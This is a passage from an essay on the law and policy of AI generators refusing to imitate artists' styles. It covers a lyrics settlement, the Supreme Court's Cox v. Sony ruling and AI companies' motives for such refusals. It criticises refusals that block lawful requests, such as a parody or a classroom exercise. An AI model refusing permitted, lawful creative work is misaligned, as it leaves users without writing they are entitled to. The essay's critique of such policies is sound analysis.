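The agreement is nonetheless a weak precedent for style. It covers only output that reproduces the publishers' lyrics or makes derivative works from their songs, and copyright plainly protects lyrics. Anthropic admitted no fault, and the judge never ruled that a developer must have guardrails. A new song in a famous lyricist's manner would fall outside the agreement unless it borrowed from a particular composition.

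Output that mixes many songs is harder to classify legally. At an October 2026 hearing, the judge suggested that such "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use (Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). At a later hearing, she called the company's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue (Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*).

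The bargaining could carry over to style. A company that already refuses prompts that name Vera gives up very little by promising a court that it will continue, so the promise is easy to offer in a settlement. An artist who could never win a court order against imitation might get one by consent. Nobody appears to have done this for style yet, but Midjourney could offer to block the *Andersen* artists' names without conceding anything about copyright.

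### Why companies refuse

Companies might refuse to imitate an artist's style because they fear lawsuits, want to protect their reputation, need the goodwill of people who license work to them, or think imitation is wrong. The motive affects how long a refusal will last. A company that only fears lawsuits will probably loosen its restrictions if courts rule in its favor.

On 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court gave such companies a reason to relax when it decided *Cox v. Sony*. Record labels had sued the internet provider Cox over subscribers who shared pirated music. According to Ochoa, the labels and others sent Cox more than 163,000 notices in two years. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for repeat infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

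All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement, which makes one party answer for another's infringement. For more than fifty years, appeals courts had allowed such claims against a company that knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it. Seven justices limited them to cases where a company encourages infringement through specific acts or offers a service with no substantial lawful use. The other two would have left room for more theories of liability.

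AI companies began citing *Cox* at once. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026) reports that Midjourney asked a court to throw out Disney's contributory infringement claim. PayAuthors reports that Stability AI cites *Cox* against the claim over car photographs. News publishers suing OpenAI dropped the theory that it had materially contributed to its users' infringement. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge refused to let the *New York Times* and the *Daily News* add new contributory theories against Microsoft. AEI's *Sony Loss Strengthens Sony Standard in Cox ISP Copyright Decision* predicts that developers will rarely be liable for what users independently choose to make, unless the developers designed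 or marketed the product for infringement.

Some claims survive *Cox*. It does not cover direct infringement, in which the company itself makes the copy, and it does not formally change the rule that a company may be liable for infringement it can control and profits from. In two early cases described in Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* (2026), judges also let contributory claims proceed, though they had to assume that the allegations were true. In one, authors alleged that NVIDIA had supplied scripts built to download a dataset containing pirated books. In the other, a photographer alleged that Twitter had ignored more than 100 notices about his pictures.

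*Cox* changes less for style than it might seem, because a developer can contribute to infringement only if a user infringes, and the user who asked for the desert market did not. The decision matters for the near copy of *The Ferry*, which a block on Vera's name does little to prevent. It also gives developers a small reason to keep refusing. The Court mentioned Cox's warnings and suspensions when it found that the company had not encouraged piracy, and a developer could cite its refusals in the same way.

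The timing also counts against contributory liability as the main motive. Journalists noticed ChatGPT's stricter treatment of authors about four months after *Cox* reduced that risk. Fear of other claims could still explain the change, because the dispute over training and market dilution remains open.

Reputation better explains the 2023 rule for pictures, since OpenAI presented it as a response to artists' concerns. Udio's relations with licensors best explain its restrictions. Sanchez told Music Business Worldwide that most rights holders and artists need a "highly controlled ecosystem" before they are comfortable with the technology. Such restrictions may well outlast a favourable ruling, because Udio would lose its catalogue if it dropped them.

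It is hard to tell whether a company is acting from conscience or fear of bad publicity, since it will say much the same things either way. It helps to look at what the company does when restraint would hurt its business. OpenAI allowed the Ghibli look while it was hugely popular, which suggests that the company's concern for artists had limits, though it doesn't prove that nobody there cared.

### Who gains and who loses

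Well-known artists gain most from refusals, and Vera, who has a modest following, may gain nothing. If a company does block her name, she may also lose a useful tool. She might want a generator to sketch a harbour in her own style before she draws it properly, and a filter on her name would block her requests along with everyone else's.

Users lose lawful writing they might want, such as a parody of King or a classroom exercise on Steinbeck's sentences. American law gives them no right to an explanation or a hearing. They can rephrase the request, but they have no one to whom they can argue that it was legitimate.

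The public also loses the chance to argue about the rule before it takes effect. The Copyright Office collected comments from artists, companies and scholars, and published its reasons for not recommending a right in style. Critics of the CREATOR Act could read its exceptions and explain why they were too narrow. ChatGPT's treatment of authors changed without an announcement, and outsiders are still using test prompts to work out whether the change applies to Dickens.

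Companies have a good answer to much of this. An illustrator may turn down a commission to imitate Vera, and so may a software company. A user who is refused owes no damages and can still write the parody himself or ask Gemini. A company can also drop a bad policy in an afternoon, while Congress might take decades to repeal a bad statute. If several companies try different rules, the results may even show which ones artists and users can accept.

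This defence is convincing as long as the companies differ, but it weakens if they converge. Every licence in Gibson's story was also lawful and voluntary, yet the filmmakers who bought them made things harder for the next filmmaker. Easy reversal is also little comfort to artists like Vera, who cannot build a career on a refusal that OpenAI may withdraw without telling her.

Companies could keep the advantages of restraint while reducing the risk that it turns into law. They could state in each refusal that it reflects company policy and that copyright does not protect style, and they could give users a way to report mistaken refusals. For licences, Gibson mentions a clause, used with some success in patent law, in which the buyer denies that it needed permission. A company that licenses a "Vera mode" could include such a clause and still pay Vera her fee.
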